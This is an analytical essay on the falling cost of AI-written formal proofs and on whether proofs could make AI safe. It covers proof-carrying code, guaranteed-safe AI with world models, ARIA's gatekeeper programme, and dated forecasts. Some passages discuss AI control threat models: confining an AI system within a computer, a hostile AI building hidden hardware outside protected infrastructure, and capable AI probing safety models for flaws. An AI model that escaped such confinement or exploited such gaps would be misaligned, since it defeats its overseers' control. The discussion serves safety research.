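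But the Lean code that comes with a paper does not always prove the paper's main claim. OpenAI posted 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and about 45% included Lean code. Xena counted 290 theorems with code and found that in about 38 cases, or 13%, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. In the paper on Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, the code proves an impressive corollary instead. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw only "checked in Lean" could easily assume that the code proves the main theorem.

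### What carries over to software

Much of the skill of proving mathematical theorems transfers directly to proving things about programs. Both kinds of proof have to be split into lemmas, and both require an agent to search large libraries and keep thousands of definitions consistent. The same general-purpose models do both. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) reports that an Anthropic engineer had Claude Opus 5.5 formalise one of the company's software packages, and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts.

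They add that a run like this finds bugs but doesn't prove the code correct, because the model chose its own description of the program. Their company, Runtime Verification, sells expert help with specifications, but their view fits the record of 2026. Almost every large success started from requirements that were already written down. These were the statement of Fermat's theorem, the fuzz tests for the libraries, the published standard for SHA-3, and the original Rocq text for the textbook translation. Most business software has nothing comparable, because its requirements are partly in people's heads and partly in the behaviour that customers rely on.

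The size of the specification matters too. Fermat's theorem takes one line to state, whereas the Signal proof rests on about 26,000 lines of trusted specifications and descriptions of the processor. Someone has to read those lines, or trust that somebody else did. Theorems in modern mathematics can also depend on long definitions. Xena describes an AI-written proof of the classification of finite simple groups whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and reports meeting nobody who claimed to have checked all of the most intricate ones.

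Proofs about software also need updating when the code changes, unlike proofs of mathematical theorems. In the cryptography project from August, the agent's proofs were shorter than the human ones, with a median of 12 lines per lemma against 17, but they relied on the solver to handle large arithmetic problems in one piece, where the human proofs used small steps. Such a proof can fail after a minor change to the code, and the error message won't show which step broke.

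When a program changes, an AI system can write a new proof instead of repairing the old one. At $3 to $5 per line, re-proving a 10,000-line program from scratch would cost $30,000 to $50,000. That is affordable once a year but not after every weekly update, so cheap repair still matters. If prices fall another tenfold, cheap repair may stop mattering, as long as the specification hasn't changed.

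The gap between a program and a physical machine, which doesn't arise for mathematical theorems, is harder to close. Anthropic's proofs about the libraries don't cover threading, code that loads while the program runs, or faults in real processors. Proofs about machine code remove the need to trust the compiler, but they add a long mathematical description of the processor, which can itself be wrong, so the xv6 team tested its description against real behaviour. Existing software can be just as hard to describe. Claude wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language and proved that it follows a formal description of standard Python. The interpreter and standard Python still disagreed on 0.05% of 1.7 million random programs, all of them known edge cases.

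### A break in the old trend, or a different ability?

The effort people needed to write proofs about software halved every seven years. At seL4's labour rate, Atmosphere's 2025 proof cost about $35 per line of code. The 2026 work on cryptographic Rust cost a few dollars per line. If that means $3 to $5, the price fell by a factor of 7 to 12 in about a year. At the earlier pace, the same fall would have taken 20 to 25 years.

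The price per line of proof has also fallen. seL4's proof took 11 person-years of work, or about $9 for each of its 165,000 lines. *Just Type It in Isabelle!* (2026) reports spending $139 on AI usage for 1,938 lines in the same prover, or about 7 cents each. That is about 1/130 of the seL4 price, though the agents had a written proof to follow and the figure leaves out the human reviewers' time. AI proofs also tend to be longer, so the reduction in price for an equivalent proof is smaller, perhaps by a third or more.

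Both comparisons exaggerate the fall in total cost, because the AI figures mostly leave out people's time and cryptographic functions are easier to specify than a kernel. But these errors would have to be very large to bring the numbers back to the old trend, so the cost of writing proofs no longer follows it.

Verification competitions measure something different from AI proof writing. SV-COMP tests what tools can do within tight computing limits and without human help, so the AI results don't contradict its slow gains. AI systems that write proofs also don't make solvers much faster, and they have done little so far for the verification of neural networks, where the main obstacles are different.

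The distinction may not matter to users for long, though. A company that submits a program and a specification and gets back a checked proof will not care whether a solver found it in ten minutes or agents found it in a week. For that company, the two records measure the same ability, but with different amounts of time needed to produce a proof. The agents still need an expert to steer them on hard projects, so they are not yet automatic in SV-COMP's sense, but the compiler and textbook projects came close.

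It is much less certain that the fall will continue at this speed. Nearly all the evidence comes from a single year, and the largest results come from companies that sell the models. Most failures like Fiducia's probably go unpublished. One big drop could be the start of a steeper trend or a one-time improvement like the one preprocessing brought to SAT solving around 2005.

A yearly test could settle this by giving agents the same unfamiliar programs and specifications, a fixed budget in dollars and no human help. For the museum of SAT solvers, researchers could still repair and run a solver from 1992, but nobody can run a language model hosted only on its developer's servers after the developer withdraws it. Later comparisons will therefore be possible only if someone records the model's results while it is available.

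## What would a proof of AI safety need besides a fast prover?

Even if AI systems wrote proofs for free, someone would still have to define "safe" mathematically, describe the surroundings in which an AI system acts, and check that the machine in use matches the one in the proof. These jobs can be small or enormous. To prove that a login program rejects wrong passwords, an engineer needs to model little more than a processor. Proving that a general AI system never causes serious harm would require a definition of harm and a model of how people respond to what they read.

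### The two main proposals

Tegmark and Omohundro want powerful computers to run only programs that come with a proof that they follow the rules. Their three-step plan builds on proof-carrying code, an idea from George Necula's 1998 thesis, in which the receiving computer checks a program's proof before running it.

1. An AI system learns how to do a task.
2. That system or another one turns what it learned into ordinary code with a proof.
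3. Chips and operating systems everywhere run only code whose proof they have checked.

Drones, robots and chip factories would contain similar checks. Secure hardware in each device would block actions until it had confirmed that the rules allow them.

The second step is the most doubtful. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that most deployed systems would not be neural networks, which they consider too messy to verify. They argue that doing without them would not reduce performance, because networks are unusually good at learning but not at running what they have learned. Hatfield-Dodds expects explicit software to perform worse than machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. The evidence so far supports his view, because nobody has turned a large language model into readable code that works as well.

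Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that no other approach can guarantee safety. By a theorem of Gödel, they reason, any property that holds in every possible case has a proof, so a system with no proof of safety must have a flaw that a clever enough attacker could find. This is correct for a finite machine, since a proof could cover its states one by one. But a machine with only 1,000 bits of memory has about 10³⁰¹ states, so a proof can exist and still be far too long to find or check.

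Dalrymple and colleagues accept weaker guarantees. In their scheme, a world model predicts the effects of an AI system's outputs, and a verifier shows that those effects meet a safety specification. The AI system can remain a black box because the verifier must approve its outputs. The guarantee may be a proof or an upper limit on the probability of harm.

World models, specifications and verifiers are each graded on a scale. World models range from a trained simulator that nobody can inspect (level 1) to one that provably agrees with the laws of physics (level 4). Level 5 needs no model, because the specification holds in every possible world. Specifications range from the intuitions of human judges (level 1) to a complete account of everything people might want (level 7). For verifiers, ordinary testing reaches level 1 or 2, and only levels 8 to 10 give strong guarantees.

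### What the three kinds of proof require

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) argues against both proposals, and Omohundro defends a narrower version of his own in replies beneath the essay. Dickson and Omohundro often address different claims because people hope to prove three very different things.

| Subject of the proof | What to specify | What to model |
|---|---|---|
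| Software and hardware around an AI system | who may do what, such as "no access without a valid password" | the processor, the memory and the attacker's powers |
| A controller with one narrow job | a safe range of states, such as "the aircraft never collide" | the physics, the sensors, possible faults and other people's responses |
| A general AI system | "no serious harm", for any output on any subject | everything the outputs can affect, including people |

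Proofs about the software surrounding an AI system can show that outsiders cannot steal the system, or that it cannot leave its part of a computer, as seL4 confined the attackers in HACMS. They don't cover what the system decides. Omohundro says he focuses on making infrastructure safe against attacks by AI, and that this needs no mathematics beyond what today's graduate students can do. Specifications for the surrounding software are the easiest to write, though in HACMS people still left out things like replayed commands. A commenter pointed out that a hostile AI system could build its own computers in hiding, outside any protected infrastructure. Omohundro called this problem "potentially huge".

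Engineers have already proved some properties of controllers. A commenter on the essay cites a 2015 proof about ACAS X, the family of aircraft collision-avoidance systems that includes ACAS Xu. Another commenter read the paper and noted that the proof assumes aircraft respond correctly to instructions and have no mechanical faults. The proof also covered only part of the problem, and the researchers studied many of the remaining issues in simulations.

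A proof about a physical system doesn't have to simulate its whole future. Omohundro's example is a weight on a spring, and adding friction makes it more realistic. Let x be the weight's distance from rest, v its speed, m its mass and k the stiffness of the spring. Its energy is

E = ½mv² + ½kx²

The spring pulls with force −kx, and friction adds −cv, where c is zero or more. The energy then changes at the rate

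v(−kx − cv) + kxv = −cv²

This is never positive, so the energy never rises above its starting value, E₀. Since ½kx² cannot exceed E₀, the weight always stays within √(2E₀/k) of its resting point. With E₀ = 1 joule and k = 200 newtons per metre, that distance is 10 centimetres.

The engineer doesn't need to know how strong the friction is, because the proof works for every c. But the weight can still go further than 10 centimetres if someone pushes it, and the proof doesn't rule this out because the model leaves out outside forces. A quantity like E, which cannot rise, is called a Lyapunov function. For complicated controllers nobody can write one by hand, so researchers train neural networks to act as one and then check the result.

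For a general AI system, nobody has written either the specification or the model. Verifiers also cannot yet handle networks of that size.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

David Dalrymple took his ideas to ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which has put £59 million into its Safeguarded AI programme. ARIA published the first plan in February 2024. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) describes the programme's central idea, a "gatekeeper" AI that would keep other AI agents within agreed limits in a particular job, such as balancing an electricity grid. Some teams would build mathematical tools, another would train AI systems to use them, and others would test the results in industry. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind gatekeepers.

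In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the programme's £18 million machine-learning part and later moved the money to the tools. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every leading model of the past year had been more capable than he expected, and that general models would soon have many of the abilities ARIA had planned to fund.

ARIA then dropped the second phase of its trials in physical industries. The trials were meant to demonstrate a much safer way to offer powerful AI than a general chat service. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's main page, this plan had depended on the possibility that companies would not make high-risk AI openly available, but companies did make it available.

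Nora Ammann took over as director, and Dalrymple became an adviser. In the revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann says she thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, and ends in late 2027. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

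The results so far are early, and ARIA has not yet reported a working system with a quantitative safety guarantee. A team working on pharmaceutical supply chains interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built mathematical models of its processes. In mid-2026 ARIA invited some teams to build security software with proofs and others to attack it. By early December it had not named the winners, but it had opened another call for teams who would work in eight-week cycles, with a central red team testing each system.

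ARIA has moved from gatekeepers and controllers to software, the easiest of the three uses. This is only weak evidence that the harder uses are infeasible, because ARIA stopped before the main industrial trials could succeed or fail. It is better evidence that time is short, since Dalrymple chose software partly because feedback comes faster there and he expected AI to change society sooner than he had planned for. AI progress has made proofs easier to produce, but it has also left less time to build the models that more ambitious proofs need.

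### The objections and the replies

#### Nobody has an adequate world model

Hatfield-Dodds argues that a world model only shifts the problem to showing that the model matches reality. He would rather its builders spent the time asking directly which dangers matter and why. Dickson adds that even a perfect set of rules would need data about the starting conditions. He cites a Google project that mapped about a millionth of one human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, a whole brain would take about 1.4 million petabytes.

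Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety method relies on beliefs about the world, and that a model at least makes them explicit. They also argue that an AI system that can reliably carry out complicated plans must be able to predict the world, so accurate models must be possible. This second argument is weaker than it looks, because a system planning a break-in has to predict only one route well, while a proof of safety has to cover every route. The system's predictions may also exist only in its parameters, where nobody can inspect them.

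Their best reply is that a guarantee can allow for errors in the model. Suppose the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step. A plan that is provably safe in the model for n steps is then safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If each step lasts a second and ε is one in a million, this comes to 99.6% for an hour but almost zero for a year. A 99% guarantee for a year would require ε below about one in three billion.

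Dalrymple and colleagues suggest short deployments, after which the system must pass verification again or switch to a safe mode. Restarting every hour doesn't by itself improve the odds over a year, because the hourly probabilities multiply to the same figure. It helps only if the checks between runs catch errors in the model. ε also wouldn't stay at one in a million if an opponent searched for situations where the model is wrong.

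People are the hardest part to model. Dalrymple and colleagues propose listing everything a person might do and requiring the proof to hold for all of it, just as the spring proof holds for any friction. This works for a pedestrian, whose speed is limited. But if a chatbot's reader might do anything with an answer, almost no useful answer can be proved safe.

#### Harm cannot be specified

Dalrymple and colleagues concede much of this. Proving that a chatbot never gives harmful advice requires a definition of harmful advice, and whether advice does harm depends on who follows it and how. The specification could instead forbid advice that the chatbot *believes* to be harmful, but that requires a reliable way to read its beliefs. A simpler measure that usually tracks harm could also fail, because a capable system may find harmful advice that the measure misses. Dickson notes that even a genuine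 photograph can mislead out of context.

A commenter on the essay, who supports proof-carrying code, shows that the problem arises even inside computers. A program might send someone else's database server a series of ordinary requests that trigger an unknown bug. A proof that the program harms nobody would need a specification that covers unknown bugs in every system the program might contact.

Dalrymple and colleagues offer several replies. A specification can forbid more than it needs to, and it can describe a whole system instead of its parts. AI systems can also propose specifications and look for gaps in them. Nobody can define exactly what it means for a car's software to recognise a pedestrian, but "the car does not hit anyone" is much easier to define. Specifying the whole system is the strongest reply for vehicles and machines, where harm is usually a physical event. It doesn't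 help much with a chatbot, because no single event captures the harm its answers can do.

Omohundro says that people who build a system should not expose the public to it if they cannot put provable bounds on its safety. His position is consistent, but for general AI systems it is a reason not to release them rather than a way to prove them safe.

In *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) argue that the limits are fundamental. They prove that no system can be safe, trusted and generally intelligent at once, where safe means that it never makes a false claim, trusted means that people assume it is safe, and generally intelligent means that it always matches or exceeds human ability. The result depends heavily on the word "always", and a system that fell short of people on a few problems could still be extremely useful.

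Young's *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* reports a proof that even simplified forms of a system verifying its own meaning are NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly. But solvers routinely handle huge industrial SAT formulas, even though SAT is also NP-complete. Other theorems rule out verifying arbitrary software, but Omohundro points out that engineers can design their systems to be easy to verify.

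#### The proof covers the model, not the world

Dickson's main example is the spacecraft that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a tool called PropCheck to prove that software bugs would not make the lander fail. The proof did not cover the physics of landing or a defective transistor. By Dickson's figures, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. Perfect software would therefore have reduced the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

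Omohundro answered this objection with the example of bridges, which engineers also design from models and which rarely collapse. A proof assistant could confirm that a new design follows every engineering rule, and anyone could check the proof without trusting the designer. A commenter replied that the rules work because designers want their bridges to stand, and that someone who wanted a bridge to fall could follow every rule and still build one that fell. Omohundro agreed that today's engineering rules would probably not withstand a powerful adversary.

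The main disagreement is over whether a proof can rely on an imperfect model of the physical world. Such a model can be good enough when nothing is searching for its mistakes, which is why bridges and aircraft are so safe. But Tegmark and Omohundro want proofs because they expect powerful AI systems to search for mistakes, and those systems would look for mistakes in the model too.

Another commenter objected that Dalrymple's approach is meant to guarantee a limit on the probability of failure, not to rule failure out. Dickson replied that a 1% chance of making a deadly pathogen would reassure nobody, and that even a rough limit would need almost as much modelling as a full proof. His second point is the important one, because a specification could require a limit of one in a billion instead of 1%.

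A partial remedy is to monitor the system while it runs, as the Landshark robot's software did in HACMS. Dalrymple and colleagues propose handing control to a simple backup if events contradict the model. This requires a safe state to retreat to, such as a car stopped at the roadside. A chatbot that has already given an answer has no such state, because it cannot take the answer back.

#### Attackers can go beneath the software

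Most proofs about programs assume that computer memory stores ones and zeros perfectly. An attack called Rowhammer breaks that assumption. An attacker who repeatedly accesses the same memory cells can flip bits in neighbouring cells and extract secret keys. Omohundro raises this example and proposes to model the chip's electrical behaviour, find every access pattern that flips bits, and have AI systems rewrite programs to avoid those patterns.

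Tegmark and Omohundro propose protecting the machine from attackers with physical access by adding sensors, such as for heat, pressure and radiation, that would erase its secret keys when they detect tampering. They admit that an attacker could deliberately trigger the erasure to disable the machine. They also want a proof that the sensors would detect every physically possible attack, which they listed as an open problem in 2023.

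Even a perfect proof helps only if it describes the machine actually in use. Dickson points out that a buyer cannot easily tell whether a device matches the one in the proof, or whether the factory added a back door. Someone using a chatbot over the internet can inspect even less. Omohundro hopes for trustworthy records of where each component came from. Ammann's plan lists the problem as unsolved and existing cryptographic methods as needing further work before they fit it.

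### What could anyone prove about a DNA synthesis machine?

Both sides keep returning to machines that make DNA from a sequence of letters, because someone could use one to make a dangerous virus. Whether a proof is feasible depends on which of these statements it has to establish:

- **Signed:** the machine makes a sequence only if an approved authority has signed it.
- **Listed:** the machine never makes a sequence from a fixed list of known pathogens.
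- **Harmless:** the machine makes a sequence only if it cannot harm people.

Engineers could prove much of the first statement today. The program that checks signatures resembles the cryptographic libraries that AI agents verified in 2026. The proof would have to assume that nobody can forge a signature, steal the authority's key, or rewire the machine to bypass the check. The last assumption is needed because the tamper-proof hardware that Omohundro wants has no proof yet. The proof would not involve any biology, so the theorem would still be true if the authority signed a dangerous sequence by mistake and the machine made it.

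The second statement requires some knowledge of biology. Software can provably reject everything on a list, but the list would not include a new pathogen, and experts must decide what belongs on it and how close a match must be to count.

The third statement needs a predictive model of the human body. Dickson argues that the only precise way to predict a new virus's effects is to simulate the virus and a whole body for years. His reference point is a 2022 simulation of 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. A body has about 36 trillion cells, and a year has about 26,000 periods of 20 minutes, so simulating a body for a year would take roughly 10¹⁸ times as much work. If simulations doubled in size every year, reaching that scale would take about 60 years, even if human cells were as simple as that one.

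A full simulation may not be the only way to assess a sequence, since biologists can often judge one by its resemblance to known sequences. But those judgements are estimates, and the third statement requires a proof. Hatfield-Dodds describes it as requiring something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a perfect model of physics could not settle whether a molecule is toxic, because the answer also depends on facts about human cells.

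One commenter's accusation that Dickson attacked a claim nobody had made is only partly fair. Tegmark and Omohundro wrote in 2023 that AI systems would not synthesise designs "unless they were provably safe for humans", which is the third statement. Dalrymple and colleagues mention machines that provably cannot make certain pathogens, but one of their worked examples also requires a limit on the risk from *any* sequence. In 2024, however, Omohundro defended only the signature check.

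Dickson is right about the third statement, and Omohundro is right that the first is feasible and useful. Omohundro notes that anyone can buy a synthesis machine for a few thousand dollars with no control over what it makes, and a proof about new machines would not affect those already sold.

### Which of the missing parts have a measured trend?

In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro cited scores from automatic theorem proving to support their optimism. One AI system proved 56.5% of the theorems in a standard collection in 2020, and another proved 82.6% in 2022. Tegmark and Omohundro expected this progress to continue, and the AI proofs of 2026 show they were right. But the scores measured only the prover, and there is much less data on the other parts of a safety proof.

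| Part | Record of progress |
|---|---|
| Writing proofs | the price per line fell about tenfold in roughly a year |
| Verifying neural networks | yearly contests, with modest recent gains on small networks |
| Verifying controllers | yearly contests, but no score to compare across years |
| Writing correct specifications | single measurements, such as faults in about 10% of two test sets |
| Defining harm | none |
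| Modelling biology and people | isolated results, such as the simulated cell |
| Tamper-proof hardware | none |

Software specifications may well be getting better, since AI systems now help to write and criticise them, but nobody has tested this on the same tasks from one year to the next. Ammann's plan lists as an open question how fast these methods will spread beyond cybersecurity.

Dickson doubts that AI will help much with world models until it is far beyond human level. He argues that experts have already spent millions of hours on these models, so more expert-level workers would add little. He underestimates what a thousand times as many workers could do, as the Claude agents' work on Fermat's Last Theorem showed. But a model of biology needs new facts from experiments, which the theorem did not. One commenter points out that even the best vaccine design has to go through months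 of trials.

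## How can these records be turned into a dated forecast?

The simplest method needs a measure of progress, a target, and the time the measure takes to double. If the measure is A today, the target is B and the doubling time is D, the wait is

D × log₂(B/A)

Suppose we measure progress by the size of the largest program a team can fully verify, and that this size has to grow from 10,000 lines, slightly more than seL4, to 10 million. That is a factor of 1,000, or about ten doublings (2¹⁰ = 1,024). The table counts from December 2026.

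| Doubling time | Wait | Target reached |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 20 years | late 2046 |
| 6 months | 5 years | late 2031 |
| 2 months | 20 months | August 2028 |

These dates only illustrate the method, because nobody has measured a doubling time for the size of verified programs. They depend more on the assumed doubling time than on the target. Raising the target tenfold adds 3.3 doublings, which delays the date by 20 months if each doubling takes six months. Changing the doubling time from six months to two years delays the date by 15 years.

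Prices give a rough estimate of the doubling time. The effort per verified line halved about every seven years between seL4 and Atmosphere. The price then fell from about $35 per line to between $3 and $5 in about a year, halving every 3.3 to 4.3 months. If the price per line doesn't depend on a program's size, each halving doubles the size of program that a fixed budget can buy. A thousandfold increase in program size would then take 70 years at the older pace and about three years at the newer one. If effort instead grows with the square of program size, each doubling of size requires two halvings of price, so the same increase would take 140 years at the older pace and six or seven at the newer one. These few data points therefore support forecasts ranging from about three years to 140.

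### The main sources of error

#### The choice of measure

Lines of proof are easy to count and make good headlines, as in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026), but sources disagree on the counts. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) gives over three million lines for the Signal project, while EconoTimes gives about 6.5 million. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) gives a billion lines for Anthropic's 123 libraries, more than five times the usual figure of 180 million. That gap equals two and a half doublings, so if the count doubles every six months, the choice of source alone would move a forecast by 15 months.

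A curve through these counts can also make growth look much steadier than it was. People wrote 165,000 lines of proof for seL4 by 2009, and Claude wrote 180 million for the libraries in 2026, an average of one doubling every 20 months. But nearly all of that growth came in the last year. The two sets of proofs also establish different things, since seL4's covers a full specification and the libraries' rule out only certain kinds of failure. Keles wants people to name the property they proved instead of calling software "formally verified", and forecasters would do well to follow that advice.

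#### A break in the trend

A 2025 forecast based on the seven-year halving time would have put the 2026 price at about $32 per verified line. The actual price was six to eleven times lower. The only evidence for the new trend, a halving every four months or so, is a comparison of two projects about a year apart. Extending that trend could produce an equally large error in the other direction, since it would have a verified line costing less than a cent by the end of 2029.

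#### Steps that do not speed up

The bottleneck formula limits how much cheaper proofs can reduce the cost of a whole project. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) gives a recent example, a project that one expert in formal methods ran with a fleet of AI agents. It finds that AI has cut the cost of producing candidate proofs, but has not by itself cut the cost of deciding which ones to trust. It also finds that machine checking was still essential, because the agents' output would have been unusable without it. People with less expertise might well need more time to decide what to trust.

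Some slow steps need to be done only once. Leip describes a plan to reuse one mathematical description of x86 processors for programs written in many languages. If that works, verifying the second program will take less time than verifying the first, even if nobody gets faster at describing processors.

#### From demonstration to general use

The CompCert compiler has been public since 2008. A Strange Attractor finds that it is used in a few safety-critical applications but isn't an option in one of the most popular surveys of developers. One reason is that the code it produces can run more slowly, because nobody has verified some of the aggressive optimisations other compilers use. A forecast that dated general use from the compiler's release would have been more than 15 years too early.

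AI could shorten such delays by proving more optimisations correct, updating proofs, and adapting verified code to the programs around it. It can do less about the reasons that *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* gives for slow defence. Software updates for medical devices need regulators' approval, older systems must keep working with other companies' products, and some operators consider an interruption worse than being hacked. A dated forecast should therefore state the adoption delay separately and add it to the date of the first demonstration.

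### How have published forecasts done so far?

#### The 2020 survey

*The 2020 Expert Survey on Formal Methods* (Garavel, ter Beek and van de Pol) asked 130 specialists in June 2020 whether they expected a "game changer" in their field.

| Answer | People who chose it |
|---|---|
| Not really | 44 |
| No answer | 38 |
| Yes, within 10 years | 23 |
| Yes, within 5 years | 16 |
| Yes, within 25 years | 9 |
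| Yes, within 2 years | 0 |

The AI-written proofs of 2026 came about six years after the survey. If they count as a game changer, then the 23 people who chose "within 10 years" were right, the 16 who chose "within 5 years" were slightly early, and the 44 who chose "not really" were wrong. The survey did not define "game changer", so someone could argue that the 44 were right.

The experts did worse at naming the cause. The single advances they suggested included automatic synthesis of controllers, generating code from models, big data and quantum computing. None of the published examples was a language model that writes proofs. But in 38 comments on another question, experts stressed that AI and formal methods could strengthen each other, and one mentioned provers that learn from human proofs.

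Their views on adoption may prove more useful. Although 90% thought formal methods would definitely or probably spread more widely in industry, the respondents saw people as a bigger obstacle than money. Asked what limits industrial use, 63.8% chose the steep learning curve and 62.3% chose developers' reluctance to change how they work. Only 26.9% chose high cost without an obvious immediate benefit. AI can help with the learning curve and the cost, but lower costs won't necessarily persuade developers who don't want proofs.

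#### Kleppmann's prediction

On 8 December 2025, Kleppmann predicted that verification was about to become vastly cheaper and would probably become mainstream "in the foreseeable future". He could imagine AI systems writing proofs without expert help within a few years. He suspected that the main obstacle would then be cultural, because people would still need to realise that the methods had become practical.

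A year later, he is clearly right about the price. Some projects have come close to full automation, though experts still steer the hardest ones. Whether verification is mainstream depends on the definition. Keles wrote in November 2026 that AI had already made it mainstream, citing the growing number of start-ups and the leaders of well-known coding tools who now discuss it. Fonseca's *Full-stack verification is the new trend* lists several of the new efforts. Harmonic's agent repaired bugs in a C library for arithmetic on large numbers and proved that a faster version was equivalent to the original. SF-Tensor is describing the language of NVIDIA's graphics processors in Lean, and a new company, &Truth, plans to prove AI-written software correct.

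This is good evidence of interest and investment, but it doesn't show how many ordinary engineers use proofs at work. Kleppmann argued that most companies avoid verification because bugs cost them less than proofs would. Cheaper proofs change that calculation for many programs, but companies could easily take more than a year to notice the change and act on it.

Forecasters on Manifold, a public prediction market, were more doubtful. The market *Will formal verification become "mainstream" before 2031?* stood at 17% in May 2026. It is very small, and it counts verification as mainstream only if a language made mainly for proofs enters the top ten of TIOBE, a popularity index for programming languages. Verification could spread widely without that happening, so the 17% is a forecast about programming languages more than about proofs. For example, an engineer who writes Rust and lets an agent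 produce Lean proofs in the background may never learn Lean.

#### Forecasts about mathematics

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of AI companies' claims, predicted that in 2029 AI would still be unable to turn arbitrary published proofs into a form that a computer can check. But in December 2024, the 127 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will an AI be able to take arbitrary proofs* collectively gave an 85% chance that AI could do this before 2030. In May 2026, forecasters on Manifold's *In 2029, will any AI be able to take an arbitrary proof* put the chance at 83%.

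Claude's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem came three months later and makes Marcus's prediction look very unlikely to hold. But success on one famous theorem doesn't settle whether a system can succeed on arbitrary ones. The Manifold market's creator will accept a system that succeeds on at least 75% of the proofs posted to the main mathematics archive in 2029. These forecasts concern only mathematics, so they support optimism about writing proofs, but not about working out what an old program is supposed to do.

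#### Forecasts of speed, and roadmaps

A Strange Attractor made the most specific published forecast of AI's effect on verification, that work would become 3 to 10 times faster over the next few years. It advised most projects to stay well below 500,000 lines of code. The speed estimate is a compromise between evidence from competition mathematics, where AI systems solved problems in about a hundredth of the time allowed to people, and from ordinary software engineering, where one study found a 56% speed-up and another a 19% slowdown.

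The forecast was probably too cautious about proof writing, given the fall in prices. It may still be right about whole projects. By its estimate, a 100,000-line program would keep 40 people busy for five years even with a tenfold speed-up. No result from 2026 directly tests the forecast for whole projects, because the largest either covered many separate libraries or proved a limited set of properties.

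Official plans mostly set directions without dates. Ammann (2026), in the plan for the UK's Safeguarded AI programme, warns that verification has not kept pace with AI agents that write in an hour what used to take teams months. ARIA divides the programme between long-term research and applying current tools to real problems. Keystone, one of the teams it funds, is trying to build software that runs large language models for many users at once, with proofs that one user's data cannot leak to another. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes the project as recently begun. The programme ends in late 2027, so its results should be an early test of what a funded team can verify in about a year.

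*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a field-wide research agenda, ranks formal verification of security properties ninth in importance. It predicts that AI coding agents will make verification cheaper and more widely applicable, but notes that proofs can cover only the parts of security that people can define formally.

### What would count as "in time"?

#### Before very capable AI

In October 2026, the Free Press Journal reported in *'It's Soon'* that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expected artificial general intelligence within two to three years, or between late 2028 and late 2029. He uses the term for a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. His co-founder Shane Legg uses a lower bar, "Minimal AGI". In November 2026, Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* that Legg put the chance of reaching it before 2028 at over 50%, with 65% as a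 provisional estimate. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, from September 2026, sets a target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher.

Hassabis and Legg know the technology well, but their company benefits if people believe them. OpenAI's date is a goal, which is weaker evidence than a forecast. Other evidence suggests slower progress. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI published *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, which found that none of six recent models met the standard it expects of its staff on any task from its own work. Researchers have also forecast much later dates. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) cites an older AI Impacts survey in which the median expert expected AI to exceed human performance in 2061. That survey predates the recent progress, so it deserves less weight now, but it shows how widely informed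 people have disagreed.

The period 2028–2029 is a sensible planning deadline, because a method ready by then will also be ready if AI arrives later. The method must also be adopted by then. If verified software takes two years to reach the machines that need it, a method needed by the end of 2029 must work by the end of 2027. If adoption took seven years, as long as the gap between seL4's proof and the helicopter flight, the method would have had to work by the end of 2022.

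#### Before attackers find the flaws

AI-assisted attacks have already started, so there is no single future date to forecast for them. Each software program has its own deadline, the day an attacker first exploits one of its flaws. The useful comparison is between how fast people and AI systems find flaws and how fast anyone fixes them.

Clubic's November 2026 article *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* reported that the year's total had already passed 100,000. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%, so the number of exploited flaws also roughly doubled, to about 1,400 in 2026.

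Fixes are lagging behind discoveries. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, also November 2026) reports VulnCheck's count of Anthropic's public list of flaws found by AI. The list had 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the programs' maintainers, so only about 4% of the total were marked as fixed. The true share could be higher, because some of the reports may be recent and maintainers may have repaired flaws without anyone updating the list, but it would have to be many times higher for fixes to keep pace with discoveries.

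Proofs could help because they rule out a whole class of flaws, including those nobody has found. But a proof about a new version of a program protects users only once they install that version, and the obstacles that slow the installation of ordinary fixes would also apply here.

### Three scenarios

The target in all three scenarios below is a checked proof that a tightly connected system of a million lines meets a full specification, with at most $10 million spent on writing the proof. The scenarios cover only software, including the software around an AI system. Nobody has measured a trend for the world models and definitions of harm that proofs about general AI would need.

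At $4 per line, roughly the 2026 price for small cryptographic programs, verifying a 10,000-line program costs $40,000. If cost grows with the square of program size, a million-line system, which is 100 times larger, costs 10,000 times as much, or $400 million. The price must fall 40-fold to reach the $10 million target, which takes 5.3 halvings.

| Scenario | Assumptions | Date |
|---|---|---|
| The older trend returns | the price halves every seven years from its 2026 level | 2064 |
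| AI proof writing sets the pace | the price halves every 3.3 to 4.3 months | mid to late 2028 |
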